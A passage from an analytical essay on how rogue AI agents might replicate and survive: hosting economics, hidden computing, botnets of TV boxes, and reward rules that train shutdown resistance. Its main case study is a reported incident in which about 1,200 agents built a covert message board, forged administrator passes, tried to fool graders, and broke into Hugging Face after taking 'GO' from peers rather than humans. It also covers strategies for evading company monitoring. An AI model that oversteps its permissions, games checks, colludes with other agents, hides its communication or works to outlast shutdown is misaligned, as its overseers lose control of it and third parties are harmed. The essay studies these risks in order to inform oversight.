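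This generously assumes that a copy might start another at any time. If a copy has to save for the full 90 days, most accounts will close before it has the money. If accounts close at random, with the same 60-day average life, only 22% last 90 days, and the average number of successors per copy falls to 0.29. Copies would need to last about 130 days on average to replace themselves.

But a copy can survive the closure of its account if it has a backup and some savings, because it can rent from another company. If it recovers this way after half of all closures, the average life of a copy doubles to 120 days, each copy leaves 1.33 successors in the simpler calculation, and the number of copies grows. Recovering from just over a third of closures would be enough for growth, or from 54% if each copy has to save for 90 days. To recover, the agent only has to do what a small business does when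 a supplier drops it, as long as another supplier will accept the agent.

A line can also die out through bad luck while it is still small. At 1.33 successors per copy, a line that starts with one copy has a 75% chance of eventually dying out, while one that starts with ten has a 6% chance if the copies' fates are independent. Growth would make the line safer, but in the earlier example the customers could support only six copies, so a few bad weeks could always end it.

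### Why openness makes takedowns correlated

The inequality compares average rates, so it doesn't account for whether copies are taken down one at a time or all together. Suppose an agent has fifty copies, each with a 10% chance of being taken down every month. If the takedowns are independent, the chance of losing all fifty in the same month is practically zero. If all fifty run under one account that has the same 10% risk, that chance is 10%, and the chance that the account lasts a year is only 28%. The average takedown rate is the same in both cases. Making copies faster would not help in the second case, because every new copy would depend on the same account.

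Sharing an account is the simplest way for copies to depend on each other, but there are others:

| What the copies share | Who could stop them all | How an honest business reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A hosting company | The hosting company | Rents from several companies |
| A wallet or payment card | Whoever controls the wallet, or the card company | Keeps money in several places |
| A rented model | The model's developer | Arranges a second supplier or uses open weights |
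| A source of income | The platform that customers use | Sells in several places |
| A name | Anyone who persuades suppliers to refuse that name | Has no honest way to do it |

An open replicator could deal with most of these as an honest business would, but using its own name is a harder problem. If an agent openly runs fifty copies under one name, a hosting company that finds one can search its records for the rest and warn its competitors. The agent could keep companies from linking the copies only by giving each company a different name, and its replication would then be disguised.

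Finding several real sponsors would partly get around this. If five people each took honest responsibility for a group of copies, and each group had the same 28% chance of lasting a year, the chance that at least one group lasted would be 81%. That assumes the groups fail independently, which they might not, since a news story about one sponsor could easily frighten the other four.

### The case for hidden computing

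METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, from November 2024, makes the fullest case that hidden computing would make shutdown impractical. It begins with agents outside anyone's control, whether they escaped or somebody released them. The agents earn money, for example by defrauding businesses by email, and use it to get chips through front companies or from ordinary shops. They then spread the chips over many small sites with no visible connection to each other. METR found no decisive barrier to this, and thought competent agents could probably keep most of the sites hidden. Police who raided one site would learn little about the others, so one takedown would no longer make others more likely.

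The people behind the threat model disagreed about how large such a population could become. It might stay small because rogue agents would have to compete with companies and criminals who use similar models and have many more chips. A larger population would also buy more hardware and deal with more people, any of whom might expose it. But the world contains many chips that nobody tracks, and some countries might be willing to sell to customers that others refuse. A government could well keep rogue agents to a tiny share of the world's computing and still fail to find the last few dozen sites.

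METR's threat model is of limited use for judging open replication because its agents live by email fraud. Fraud has victims, so the police have a reason to search for these agents from the start, and the agents have to hide just as early. The police might never look for an agent that did honest work.

Hiding also slows an agent down. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that AI "worms", which spread between machines, have to trade speed for stealth because sending several gigabytes to each new machine is easy to notice. The same trade-off applies to the race. If concealment triples a copy's average life from 60 to 180 days but also triples the wait for a new copy from 90 to 270 days, each copy still produces an average of 0.67 successors.

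### Why people might leave a copy alone

Suppose an unauthorised copy runs an appointment service for dentists. It tells them it is an AI and pays for its server on time. The hosting company would lose a reliable customer by closing the account. The police would need to suspect an offence, and there may be no obvious one. If the copy uses open weights, the model's developer has no account to close. The agent's owner would have the best grounds to object, but she may be dead or unaware of the copy.

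Some people might want to keep a replicating agent. A commenter on the forum post *personality self replicators* argues that OpenClaw became popular despite offering little benefit for the risk, because people are fascinated by "having a pet gremlin". People who feel that way about an agent are unlikely to report it, and a few might pay its bills.

Customers who depend on a copy also give it some protection. In *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, the theoretical biologist alexwasburne points out that tools, from obsidian blades to scalpels, have always spread by being useful to people. A useful copy might last for a similar reason, because its customers would pay for it and complain if anyone tried to remove it. This is only an analogy, and the essay also cites a rule from ecology that gives reason to doubt it. When species compete for one limited resource, the species that can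 survive on the least of it wins. A rogue copy has to keep a large reserve and has nobody to repair it, so an authorised agent could probably offer the dentists the same service for less.

The dentists also need an appointment service, but it doesn't have to be this particular agent. If the hosting company discovered that its customer was an AI copy, it might give the dentists a month to switch before closing the account. The copy could use that month to move, but it would still lose the account.

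In most cases, toleration seems only to postpone the problem, though an unnoticed copy might run for years. But all copies depend on the hosting companies' indifference. If one rogue agent did serious harm, many companies might start checking their customers in the same week, including customers that had done nothing wrong.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* makes the stronger claim that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence", because agents can spread over several companies and countries and pay from their own wallets. This is right if it means that controls are unlikely to make such agents impossible. But reducing prevalence can also end a line of agents. Controls that find only some of the copies can still bring the average number of successors per copy below one, and the line then dies out. Public health officials end outbreaks in the same way, without tracing every case.

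### Open weights and closed models

An agent is also harder to stop if it uses lawfully downloaded open weights. The developer cannot take those weights back, so the agent starts with one fewer shared dependency.

*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* treats getting the weights out as a prerequisite for replicating a closed model. Stealing them would take hacking or deception, and would give the developer, a rich and technically skilled company, a strong reason to hunt for the copy. An agent that rents access to the model instead commits no theft, but the developer can still cut off that access. The developer can see every request the copies send, so it might recognise them by their behavior even if they used several accounts.

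The claim that the open route is enough therefore applies mainly to open-weight models, or to agents that can switch to one when a developer cuts them off. Good open models can be expensive to run. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Just holding it in memory would take at least 13 H100s, which would cost about $780 to $1,250 a day at the rental prices used earlier. Compressing the weights would reduce the cost, but a copy that needed this model would still have to earn several times as much as the one in the cost example. A smaller model would cost less but would be more likely to make the kind of mistake that ends a copy.

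### When paid hosting is refused

An agent that every ordinary hosting company refused might look for a host that nobody controls. The post *personality self replicators* describes a project called Moltbunker, which promised to let agents run and copy themselves across a decentralised network "without centralized gatekeepers". The post says the project is likely a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working version could plausibly appear within a year. On such a network, an agent could keep running despite many objections without being any better at hiding, because no single company could close its account.

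It might otherwise have to use machines without their owners' knowledge. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether cheap internet-connected devices could host an AI model. This is the Anthropic research in which small models managed the separate steps of replication but struggled with the whole sequence. The researchers ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open Google model with 26 billion parameters, on fifteen Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model was too big for one box, so each box held two of its layers.

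Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. For $150 a day, the scaffold-only agent in the earlier example could buy about fifty times as many output tokens from a much better model. A copy on TV boxes pays no rent for its hardware, but it would find it very hard to do enough work to support itself.

The researchers tested copying separately, on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. However, Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices and ran on a separate server. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each device, and no other open model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), Anthropic calls the result an upper bound on real-world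 success because the devices accepted commands without a login.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, accepts that self-replicating models are coming but has doubts about this demonstration. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he called the term "somewhat of a misnomer" here, because splitting a model over several devices is not the same as making a full copy on each one. He expects AI to change the costs of attack and defence more than the kinds of attack. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, was less sceptical and would have started to worry seriously about the summer of 2027.

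The study contains one sign that such copies could improve without retraining. Volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that when a nine-billion-parameter model left notes for its successors, its success rate at setting up a model on a device rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%.

Even a very large network of these devices would have little computing power. The Kimwolf botnet (a network of hijacked devices) infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. According to Volny.centrum.cz, Anthropic estimates that a network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, with a combined power of at most 40 H100s. That is enough for only twenty copies of the agent that uses two H100s. Renting 40 H100s would cost $2,400 to $3,840 a day, so an agent with money and a willing hosting company would have no reason to prefer the TV boxes.

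The boxes offer resistance to shutdown because, as Zhou and Freeman put it, "there's no centralized point to shut off". But the same race applies. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the network would keep growing only if each infected device infected enough others. Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) gives an estimate of one to two days to reach another host.

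Internet providers have dealt with something similar before. After the Mirai botnet appeared in 2016, quarantining infected customers cleaned up 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. If devices were cleaned at a steady rate, those figures imply an average infection of about 5.5 days with quarantine and 10.4 days without. The setup times that Volny.centrum.cz reports then allow a rough comparison:

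| Model | Setup time | Successors with quarantine | Successors without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 28–51 hours | 2.6–4.8 | 4.9–8.9 |
| Larger | 71–150 hours | 0.9–1.9 | 1.7–3.5 |

By this estimate, quarantine alone would not stop the smaller model, and would stop the larger one only if its setup was slow. But the estimate favours the agent, because it assumes that every attempt works, that there are always more devices to infect, and that each copy runs on one device. At the quarantine rate, a copy spread over fifteen boxes would lose the first after about nine hours on average, and would then fail unless it had spares. However, Mirai was much easier to recognise than a new and adaptable program might be.

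Devices are therefore a weak fallback for now, though they could become a better one as small models improve. Using them also requires an agent to break into other people's property, which open replication does not. An agent that had survived only by paying its bills might be unable to switch to this approach.

### When stealth becomes necessary

Whether an agent needs stealth depends on how many of its possible suppliers refuse to serve it and whether they recognise it when it tries again.

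| Who refuses the agent | What can still work | Does every remaining route need concealment? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Open replication | No |
| One hosting company | Moving openly to another | No |
| Every hosting company in one country | Moving openly abroad, if a company there accepts the agent | No |
| Every supplier it could openly use | A front business or hidden computing | Yes |

Whether stealth is a residual skill depends on enforcement. Where nobody enforces a ban, open replication can last without it. If active enforcement reaches every supplier, an agent that can hide neither its activity nor its identity will eventually have nowhere left to run. One company closing one account is far short of that level of enforcement.

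Even then, stealth is residual only if concealment counts as a single skill and commercial training leaves an agent unable to stay concealed from people who are looking for it. If deceiving a hosting company and hiding a server count as separate skills, neither is necessary on every route. Commercial training may also supply some of both. No published test measures whether an agent can stay concealed from such people for months.

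The open route is still available, because Conway Research knowingly rents servers to agents. But to last, a family of copies would need several such companies, and they would have to keep renting to the family after one of its copies had caused trouble.

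## Intent, goals and authorisation

An agent can set up an authorised copy and an unauthorised one with the same commands, so a test of its skills can't distinguish between the two. Attributing the difference to intent is ambiguous, because "intent" can refer to at least four things, which often conflict.

| Possible meaning | Where to look for it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's purpose in training | Design documents, and what the training rewarded | Training can reward behavior that the developer didn't want |
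| The deployer's instruction | The prompt from the person or firm using the agent | An agent can follow the words and defeat the point |
| The model's propensity | Its behavior over many trials | It changes with the situation |
| Authorisation | Permissions, approvals and logs | People approve things they haven't read, and approvals can be fake |

Whether a copy is rogue depends only on authorisation. The agent's intent and goals help to explain why it acts without authorisation and how likely it is to do so again.

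### The Hugging Face incident

All four diverged in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

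OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet, but it let them install software from an internal store. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, then noticed that it could leave messages in the store as folder names. Other agents soon found them. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store.

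Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had learned from the paper describing ExploitGym that a grader might also check how they got the flag, and they didn't know that OpenAI's version left out this check. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool it. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find out how the check worked.

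OpenAI did not want any of this, but its training had encouraged some of it. According to its technical report, OpenAI had trained the main model, a research prototype, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, both of which customers like. OpenAI believes that the secret messaging grew out of the teamwork training. During one training run, agents also searched increasingly often for hidden files and grading code, and the training reinforced this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

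The instructions were clearer, telling each agent to use only the specified flaw and warning that any other method would fail. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) compares such agents to a genie that grants a wish literally instead of as the wisher meant it. These agents disobeyed both the words and the purpose of their instructions, so the comparison suits them less well than it suits an agent that cancels your phone plan when you ask it to save money on the plan.

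The agents also knew that they had no permission. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Even so, METR found that 533 agents had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and that over 90% of them quickly joined in. In a report quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI calls this the first known case of an agent collective attacking "without authorization". If acting without authorization makes an agent rogue, these agents clearly were.

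### Rogue agents and self-sovereign agents

Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that the agents were rogue but not self-sovereign. Their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so as a last resort somebody could have found the machines and shut them down. The agents took control of other people's machines, including Hugging Face's servers and a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal, but used them only to reach the internet and run commands.

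An agent can be rogue, self-funding, both or neither:

| | Earns its own hosting costs | Somebody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | An Automaton whose installer chose to let it trade and replicate | A firm's customer service agent |
| **Not authorised** | A translation agent that copies itself after its owner's death and lives on its fees | The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face |

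Ball has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they plan to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. If such a person used open weights and paid for the first servers, the agents would have authorisation at the start, but a few months later there might be nobody able to withdraw that authorisation. Ball thinks people may come to see such a release as a crime. He could be right even if the releaser approved every copy, because an authorised agent can do a great deal of harm.

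In CNAS's terms, the OpenAI agents were closer to persistent than to sovereign, because each had a test to pass. But within days, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting passwords and access for the group, and one observed that they had "diverged" from the original challenge. This was close to evolving their directives, although survival did not become their new goal.

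Some agents gave up their own runs to help the others. Experiments on the board needed volunteers, and taking part would probably ruin a volunteer's chance of passing or crash it. One agent was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it did. An agent that wants to finish a job has a reason to keep itself running, but for the same reason it may be expendable when others can carry on. The agent that started the board, for instance, passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget.

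This is weaker evidence against self-preservation than it appears, because many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, and the agents that recruited them pressured them heavily. An agent with more to lose, or with no peers to take over, might behave differently.

The evidence that no agent replicated also has a gap. METR's investigation stopped at 13 July, but on 19 July agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own computers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*, argues that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July, though it doesn't establish that they did. The 19 July break-in shows that unauthorised activity can continue without replication, because according to OpenAI, a different model's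 agents carried it out using keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind.

### Permission from other agents

The agents had no authorisation from OpenAI or Hugging Face, but they built an elaborate system for authorising each other. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and GO to control shared work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they adopted digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. By 13 July at least 19 agents had published signing keys and sent 429 signed messages.

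Some agents took this system seriously. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that the email might be manipulative, so it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first agent obeyed, though both were using a computer system that the group had hacked. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers because nobody had asked for an attack on a real company. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent took this as authorisation and ran the code.

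These agents took permission into account but were wrong about who could give it. A signature could prove which agent had written "GO", but no human had given that agent the power to approve anything. The agents also rarely considered asking someone who had that power. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

METR used agents to help it read transcripts of the incident, and one of them made a similar mistake. It suggested that a malicious change to Hugging Face's code might be less concerning because the board had approved it.

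This kind of error may be easier to correct than a desire to survive. OpenAI is training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Companies that use teams of agents will want this too, because a purchasing agent that follows instructions from any program that messages it would soon cost them a lot of money.

### Harder cases

Suppose an agent's owner dies, and the agent keeps paying for its one server, as she told it to. It would be strange to call the agent rogue right after her death, because it has done nothing new and nobody has cancelled the instruction. Her executor takes over her accounts and can decide whether to keep the agent. It becomes rogue if it ignores his decision or starts a copy without asking him. But if she left enough money for five years of hosting and told nobody about the agent, he might never make a decision, and her instruction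 would become a weaker justification for running the agent as time passed.

An owner might also tell her agent to survive. This is the goal people most often associate with rogue AI, and it would make the agent sovereign in CNAS's sense. The agent still isn't rogue, because its owner asked for this and can approve copies on servers she rents. If she later tells it to stop and it follows the older instruction instead, it becomes rogue even though its goal hasn't changed. She also can't authorise a copy on a stranger's computer, just as OpenAI could not have authorised an attack on Hugging Face.

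Authorisation is easier to judge when there is a quota. If a firm allows its agent five copies and the agent makes a sixth to finish a report on time, the sixth is rogue, even though the agent was trying to do what the firm wanted. The firm can approve the copy afterwards if it doesn't mind, and can raise the quota if this keeps happening, so calling one extra server "rogue" is less harsh than it may seem. The surplus copies in the Shanghai load-balancing test were harder to judge because the limit was less clear.

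A company director who signs whatever his AI agent puts in front of him creates a complete record of authorisation without making a real decision. If he knew he was approving copies of it but didn't bother with the details, the copies are authorised, even though he supervised badly. The copies are rogue if the agent got his signature by describing fifty of them as "routine maintenance", because he approved only maintenance. The signature is identical in both cases, so an investigator would also need to see the request.

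Something close to this happened at OpenAI. On 27 June, security responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. They let the evaluation continue, but they had hardly approved everything its agents might do. If failing to stop an agent counted as authorising it, a busy security team could authorise an agent's actions without meaning to.

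### What agents do unprompted

Most replication experiments reveal little about whether agents would copy themselves unprompted, because the researchers told them to do it. METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) examined whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI might set up "rogue deployments", running agents there for purposes the company hadn't approved. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded that models had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments at all four companies.

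An agent might start an unauthorised copy of itself just to finish a task, without aiming to keep the copy running afterwards. Companies train models very hard to finish tasks and usually limit how much computing the models can use, so a model can improve its chances by getting more. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It noted that the grader checked only the answers, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead.

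Many employees let an agent act with all their permissions, because an agent that keeps asking for approval is slow and annoying. The agent can then start cloud jobs just as the employee can, which gives it an opportunity to replicate.

The agents could take about as much computing power as the employee had access to, run other agents on it and hide this from a casual observer. They were much worse at staying hidden from Anthropic's monitoring. A METR researcher who spent three weeks at the company collected 32 strategies for evading that monitoring, half of which were effective. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the effective strategies from the ineffective ones. The researcher expected the company to catch a misaligned Claude within days, or at most weeks.

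These findings fit the view that starting a rogue copy takes only ordinary skills, while surviving a determined search takes more than that. Earning money was another weakness. METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as it could, and the model made nothing in any of four attempts.

The evidence of motive is more indirect and comes mainly from models cheating on tasks. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts. But a model that cheats on a test might not start a copy of itself, and developers report far less cheating on easier tasks.

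Propensity can also vary greatly even when the weights stay the same. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The number of attacks would still depend on how many agents were running. If one agent in ten attacked in the test setting, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 1,000, or about 20 attackers among 20,000 agents. An unauthorised copy might also run with different software and without the instructions that made it safer.

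Some agents have done things nobody asked for outside their developers' systems. The UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 security tests on seven models with internet access and found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of the runs, according to Scientific American. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and may have deceived the maintainer, who rejected the code. Agents also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, even if they weren't copies of the earlier ones.

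The case closest to self-funding comes from a team affiliated with Alibaba. During training, an agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and produced network traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. According to the team's report, quoted in PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026), the agent had not been prompted to do either. The traffic alone can't show whether the agent was mining to earn money, which it could use to rent a server, or because it had come across mining software in its training data.

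METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents show that the problem isn't confined to one company's mistake. Their rate is unknown because nobody knows how many comparable runs passed without trouble.

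### Can anyone observe intent?

A regulator basing rules on intent would need a way to detect it. The most direct evidence is a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' chains of thought were remarkably explicit. OpenAI was not monitoring chains of thought on this evaluation, but it estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

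The agents may have been frank because they didn't expect their reasoning to count against them. At least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions to fool the grader they imagined. About 7% managed to fake part of it, though METR found only small tests of this. They showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. An agent that expected a hostile reader might write much less.

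METR also had far too much text for people to read. Many of its roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, so it left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied. Reading a model's reasoning can give a good idea of its goals, but a regulator couldn't safely rely on it to prove that an agent had no bad goals.

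Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of the models' intent is convenient for OpenAI because it draws attention away from the company's neglect of basic engineering. Scientific American points out that "rogue" suggests agents that rebelled or became malicious. Defining "rogue" by authorisation avoids some of these problems, because the definition doesn't require an agent to have intentions, and a lack of authorisation for an attack doesn't excuse the company that ran the agents.

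Records also tend to show whether an action was authorised, even when they don't show the agent's goal. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, without anyone having to decide what the agents wanted. It found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's software store. OpenAI's responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and they only needed to know that no member of staff had set them up. The Alibaba team likewise found its agent through security alerts.

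But even with these records, OpenAI did not link the agents to Hugging Face until 20 July, 12 days after they reached the internet. Many of OpenAI's research jobs had used the same login, which made it harder to tell from the login alone which agent had done what. The agents also forged administrator passes that the software store accepted as real, and a log can show that a pass was accepted without showing that anyone had the right to issue it.

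Intent still matters for deciding what to do about an unauthorised copy. A firm can let an extra copy finish if it is only completing a report, but a copy that is trying to outlast its owner may already have made others. Evidence that a model tends to copy itself without authorisation can also warn its developer before it does so. The argument that regulators should look to intent and oversight would therefore be better if it replaced intent with authorisation and kept intent as useful but uncertain evidence.

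A lack of authorisation is also easiest to overlook when an agent replicates through legitimate accounts. If an agent rents a server through its owner's account without asking her, she will have no record of approving the order, but she will notice this only if she compares her bill with what she asked for. If she does that once a month, the copy on that server could have several weeks to rent a server of its own.

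## Rules and oversight that do not depend on skills

An owner who checks her hosting bill against her own orders can find an unauthorised copy without knowing anything about her agent's abilities. Regulators could require such checks, limit models' abilities, or forbid developers from training models to replicate. Some of these rules could end an open replicator within a month, while others would barely affect it.

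### Limits on what a model can do

A capability limit bars a developer from releasing a model that can do something dangerous, or requires extra safeguards first. A limit strict enough to cover the skills needed to replicate through legitimate accounts would also restrict every good coding agent on the market. A limit based on the ability to forge documents or hide from investigators would leave most useful models unrestricted, but a model well below that limit could still copy itself through its owner's account.

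In Beijing in March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, agreed on a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A shop's hosting software can add copies under an engineer's rule without crossing this line, but an agent that gives the same commands without anyone's approval crosses it.

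The words "be able to" make the red line depend on ability. Read strictly, an agent with a company card and a login for a cloud host has already crossed it, because the agent could copy its scaffold without asking anyone. A developer could comply by making the model worse at running servers, which customers would not want. Alternatively, the agent's owner could set her account to require her approval before any new server starts. The second option is practical, and it makes the red line a rule about permissions.

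The word "assistance" causes a smaller problem. A firm that tells its agent to set up three copies overnight has approved them but doesn't help make them, because it bought the agent to do such work unaided. A regulator writing the red line into law would probably drop "assistance" and put more effort into defining "explicit", since people often approve things they haven't read.

### How companies' own rules changed

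AI companies at first treated replication as an ability that might delay a release. Air and colleagues trace how this changed at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Company rules | Earlier treatment of replication | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A trigger for stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 | A "checkpoint" that does not require ASL-3 (version 2.0, 2024), then no place among the ASL-3 thresholds (version 3.0, 2026) |
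| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A tracked category, which could delay a release | A research category, which cannot (version 2, 2025) |

Anthropic's checkpoint was whether a model could do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours, so by 2024 the company was already using an ordinary commercial skill as its warning sign for autonomy. OpenAI's research categories cover dangers that could be severe but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. Under version 2, OpenAI would still study a model that was very good at replicating, but that ability alone would not stop the model's release.

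METR has also given the subject a lower priority. Its Frontier Risk Report covers unauthorised agents inside AI companies, where an agent can use the company's best models and chips without paying for them.

These changes make sense if replication mostly takes ordinary skills. A threshold that every new coding model crosses does not help a developer choose between them. A cynic might add that the threshold disappeared just as Anthropic's models were getting much better at installing copies. Anthropic still studies replication, and published its research on television boxes in October 2026, but this work no longer affects what it sells.

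The public therefore depends more on what developers choose to publish, and they publish little about agents. Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* reports on an index of 30 AI agents compiled by researchers at Cambridge and other universities. Only four had formal safety documents about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Twenty-three had no data from outside testers.

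### What capability tests are still good for

Even if no skill is specific to rogue replication, a test can show how urgent the other rules are. Agents are still poor at earning money, so today a copy will usually shut down when its owner stops paying for it. If a test showed that agents regularly earned more than their hosting cost, regulators would know they could no longer count on this. They can't get that warning from records of accounts and approvals, which contain nothing unusual until an unauthorised copy exists.

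Developers also use tests to argue that a model is safe because it can't do harm. A model that fails at forgery and hacking may still be able to replicate, because using legitimate accounts requires neither. But a model that can't keep any server running for more than a week can't sustain a copy of itself, however it got the server. Developers making this argument should therefore concentrate on tests of routine server upkeep, which get much less attention than hacking.

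The argument can fail if the tester mistakes unwillingness for inability. In the break-in experiments, GPT-5.4 refused to take part in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36, or 33%. A tester who counted refusals as failures would have reported a success rate of 15%, and a different prompt might have prevented many of those refusals.

Also, a model that can't replicate today may be able to later, because someone can give it better software or, if its weights are public, train it further. A developer's claim that a model can't replicate therefore needs a date, and perhaps an expiry date.

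### Two ways to train an administrator

A ban on training for self-replication sounds more precise than a limit on ability. Comparing an ordinary commercial training curriculum with one that rewards unauthorised survival shows what the ban would cover.

| What an inspector examines | Commercial curriculum | Survival curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Rent a server, restore a crashed website, reconcile the accounts, win a customer | The same tasks, plus episodes in which the owner withdraws permission |
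| Reward rule | Points for finishing the customer's job within budget | Points for copies that are still running after the owner withdraws permission |
| Stated purpose | "Business assistant" | "Service continuity" |

The two curricula have nearly the same task lists, so an inspector who read only those might approve both or ban both. The stated purpose is worse evidence, because a developer can easily rewrite it. The reward rule is the most useful of the three, because it determines which behavior the training strengthens.

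Suppose a training episode lasts 100 hours, and the agent's owner orders it to stop at hour 60. The table shows how an agent that obeys and one that finds a way to keep running would score under three reward rules.

| Reward rule | Agent that stops | Agent that keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One point for every hour of running | 60 | 100 |
| One point for every authorised hour | 60 | 60 |
| One point for every authorised hour, minus one for every unauthorised hour | 60 | 20 |

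The first rule trains the agent to resist its owner. The second gives it no incentive to obey or disobey, and only the third trains it to stop. An inspector could identify which rule a developer was using by running the scoring program on two recorded episodes, one of each kind. The inspector would need access to the program but would not have to judge the model's goals.

A neutral label can hide who stopped the server. If the developer's records call the owner's shutdown order a "node failure", the survival curriculum looks like training in repair work, which cloud engineers do routinely. The automated shutdowns in the Shanghai termination test had a similar ambiguity. The inspector would have to check the program that runs each episode to see whether the "failure" stands for a broken disk or a person's decision.

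An honest developer could accidentally reward agents for running after an authorised order to stop. For example, a team that wants reliable agents might give points for every hour of uptime without considering stop orders. OpenAI's training also unintentionally encouraged agents to look for grading code. Banning rewards for running after an authorised stop order would therefore be better than banning training "aimed at" replication, because inspectors would not have to prove intent.

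Such a ban would still be hard to enforce. In many training tasks, another AI model awards the points, so an inspector can test examples but can't read the scoring rule. There may also be too many tasks to examine. If one task in 1,000 rewards survival, an inspector who picks 100 at random has a 90% chance of finding none that do, and would need to examine about 3,000 to cut that chance to 5%. Nobody would inspect a hobbyist training an open-weight model on a rented server.

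Researchers would need an exemption, because one way to find out the worst a model could do is to train it for the task and then test it. A developer could misuse that exemption, so it would have to limit what can be done with the trained model afterwards.

Even if perfectly enforced, the ban would not affect replication through legitimate accounts, because agents learn renting, bookkeeping and sales in commercial training. It could stop developers from training agents to resist shutdown. That would matter little while everyone tolerates a copy, but a good deal once somebody tries to remove it.

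### Rules on conduct

The remaining rules apply to what agents and the people around them do. Each would affect an open replicator differently.

| Measure | What it detects | Whom it burdens | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYC checks at hosting companies | A customer with no provable identity | Hosting companies, and customers with good reasons to stay anonymous | Accounts that an owner has already opened |
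| A named responsible person | An agent that nobody will answer for | Small users without lawyers or insurers | People who lend their names without looking |
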